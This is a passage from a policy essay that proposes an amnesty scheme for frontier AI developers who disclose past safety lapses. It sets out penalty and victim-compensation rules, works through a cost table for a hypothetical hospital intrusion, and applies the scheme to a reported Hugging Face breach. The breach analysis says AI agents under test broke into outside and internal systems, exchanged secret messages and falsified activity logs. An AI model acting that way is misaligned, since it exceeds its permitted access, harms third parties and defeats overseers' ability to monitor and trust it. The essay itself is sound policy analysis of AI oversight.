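8. A panel of technical experts and a judge decides each case and publishes its reasons. An independent evaluator checks the account and interviews staff without a manager present, and victims can question the applicant, as they could in South Africa. If the panel refuses the application, nobody can use the confession, or evidence it led to, against the company. The EPA mostly relies on companies to certify that they meet its conditions, which is faster but too trusting for a handful of dangerous cases.

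9. A developer pays no federal or state penalty if it comes forward before any outsider has discovered the lapse. If an outsider has found the harm or is about to publish, it pays half. It gets no discount once investigators have identified it as the source. For a developer that disclosed before the scheme opened, the panel looks at what outsiders knew on the day of disclosure. The EU's graded cartel fines are the nearest model. A flat waiver would be simpler, but would give a developer less reason to hurry.

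10. If the victims had not noticed the lapse when the developer came forward, the developer pays 55 percent of their proven losses and a levy on other frontier developers pays the rest. Victims who had already noticed keep their full claims, as do investors and business partners. The nearest precedent is the US limit on a leniency applicant's damages, but there the other cartel members pay the rest, whereas the levy would fall on developers that had no part in the lapse. A public fund would avoid that unfairness at taxpayers' expense. Leaving every claim intact would be the fairest to victims on paper, but fewer would ever learn that they had one.

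11. Employees who cooperate get protection from prosecution, dismissal and lawsuits over confidential information, even if the company fails the disclosure test. An employee can also apply without the company. The antitrust policy for individuals provides the model, although it covers only criminal charges. Managers who understood the danger and overruled a warning do not qualify. Protecting only people with no part in the lapse would be easier to defend in public, but it would silence many of the people who know most.

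12. The amnesty is provisional until the evaluator has finished, as in US cartel cases. A developer can correct an honest mistake within 30 days of discovering it, but loses the benefit if it deliberately hid something or punished an employee for speaking. A court decides disputes, because the authority might misjudge a case, as prosecutors did with Stolt-Nielsen. Automatic forfeiture for any serious omission would be harder to abuse, but Anthropic's missed fourth intrusion shows how it could punish an honest applicant.

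13. When the window closes, companies must report any serious past lapse they know about, and pay a heavy penalty if they don't. The government also publishes a higher charge for confessing to lapses from after the cutoff, following the IRS, which raised its price with each offshore programme. It could instead promise never to offer leniency again, but few developers would believe it.

### An intrusion that nobody else knows about

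Suppose the hospital intrusion happened before the cutoff, and the developer discovers it in March, while the window is open. It calls the authority and gets a marker for every cybersecurity test it ran that year. Within a week, the coordinator tells the hospital to replace its passwords. The developer submits its account by day 90, and must include any other serious lapse from those tests. The evaluator interviews the ten employees who knew about the intrusion, and the hospital compares the account with its own network logs.

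The developer avoids the $10m fine. It owes 55 percent of the $60m in damages, or $33m, and loses $15m of business, so disclosing the failure costs it $48m. The levy pays the hospital and its patients the other $27m. If six other developers share that equally, each pays $4.5m for a failure it had no part in.

Whether the developer applies depends on the risk of discovery. The table assumes that staying silent carries no extra penalty.

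| Who might reveal the intrusion | Detection probability | Expected cost of silence | Cost of confessing | Better choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 0.20 | $20m | $48m | Silence |
| Outsiders, and ten protected employees | 0.52 | $52m | $48m | Confession |
| Outsiders, and an auditor with a 40 percent chance of finding it | 0.52 | $52m | $48m | Confession |
| All of them | 0.71 | $71m | $48m | Confession |

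The amnesty would therefore fail if Congress passed it without making discovery more likely. The auditors that developers have promised to hire could help, but only if they search old transcripts as well as monitor new models. A penalty for concealment could also work, but it would have to exceed $140m if the detection probability stayed at 0.2.

In the middle rows, confessing costs the developer only about $4m less than staying silent. If it also had to repay the $14m it saved by not isolating its test machines, confessing would cost $62m and the developer would stay silent. The scheme therefore doesn't require repayment for past lapses. A careful rival that spent $14m on isolation would still be better off than the developer, whose payments to victims alone come to $33m.

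If a court struck down the scheme after a developer confessed, the developer would lose $85m. At a detection probability of 0.52, it should therefore apply only if it is at least about 89 percent sure that the protection will hold. The developer could also still face a European fine.

Even if Congress rejects the levy, the hospital and its patients would together receive $33m, compared with an average of about $31m if the developer stayed silent and the detection probability were the same. But the gain would be small, and some victims would reasonably prefer to keep the right to sue for their full losses.

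### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach long before such a scheme could open, so it would have to apply under the clause for earlier disclosures. Because Hugging Face had already found the attack but not its source, OpenAI would qualify for at most half the waiver.

OpenAI's account would have to start well before the breach and cover the behaviour that an internal team raised in late May, who received that warning, and what those people had the power to stop. It would also have to include the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems, their secret messages, the falsified activity logs, and any other serious lapse from the same set of tests. The evidence about the messages and logs emerged only in late August, so OpenAI might not have been able to include it in July. The correction rule would protect the company if it had honestly missed them.

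The panel would then have to decide whether OpenAI had been reckless. OpenAI would not qualify for amnesty if managers understood that the agents could reach outside systems and let the tests continue without better safeguards. It might qualify if the warnings described a different problem or never reached anyone who could stop the tests.

OpenAI might gain little even if it succeeded. California did not require a report of the breach, and the FTC has not announced a penalty. If federal and state authorities would otherwise have fined the company $20m, it would pay $10m instead. It would also owe any damages that Hugging Face could prove in court, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack first. The scheme would not affect a European fine or claims by investors and business partners.

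The public already knows about this breach, so the main benefit of an application would be a fuller account of the missed warnings. The scheme might have achieved more if it had existed in late May. OpenAI could then have qualified for the full waiver by reporting its team's concerns before any outsider knew about them. Several weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, an evaluator might have asked what was stopping them from reaching the internet.
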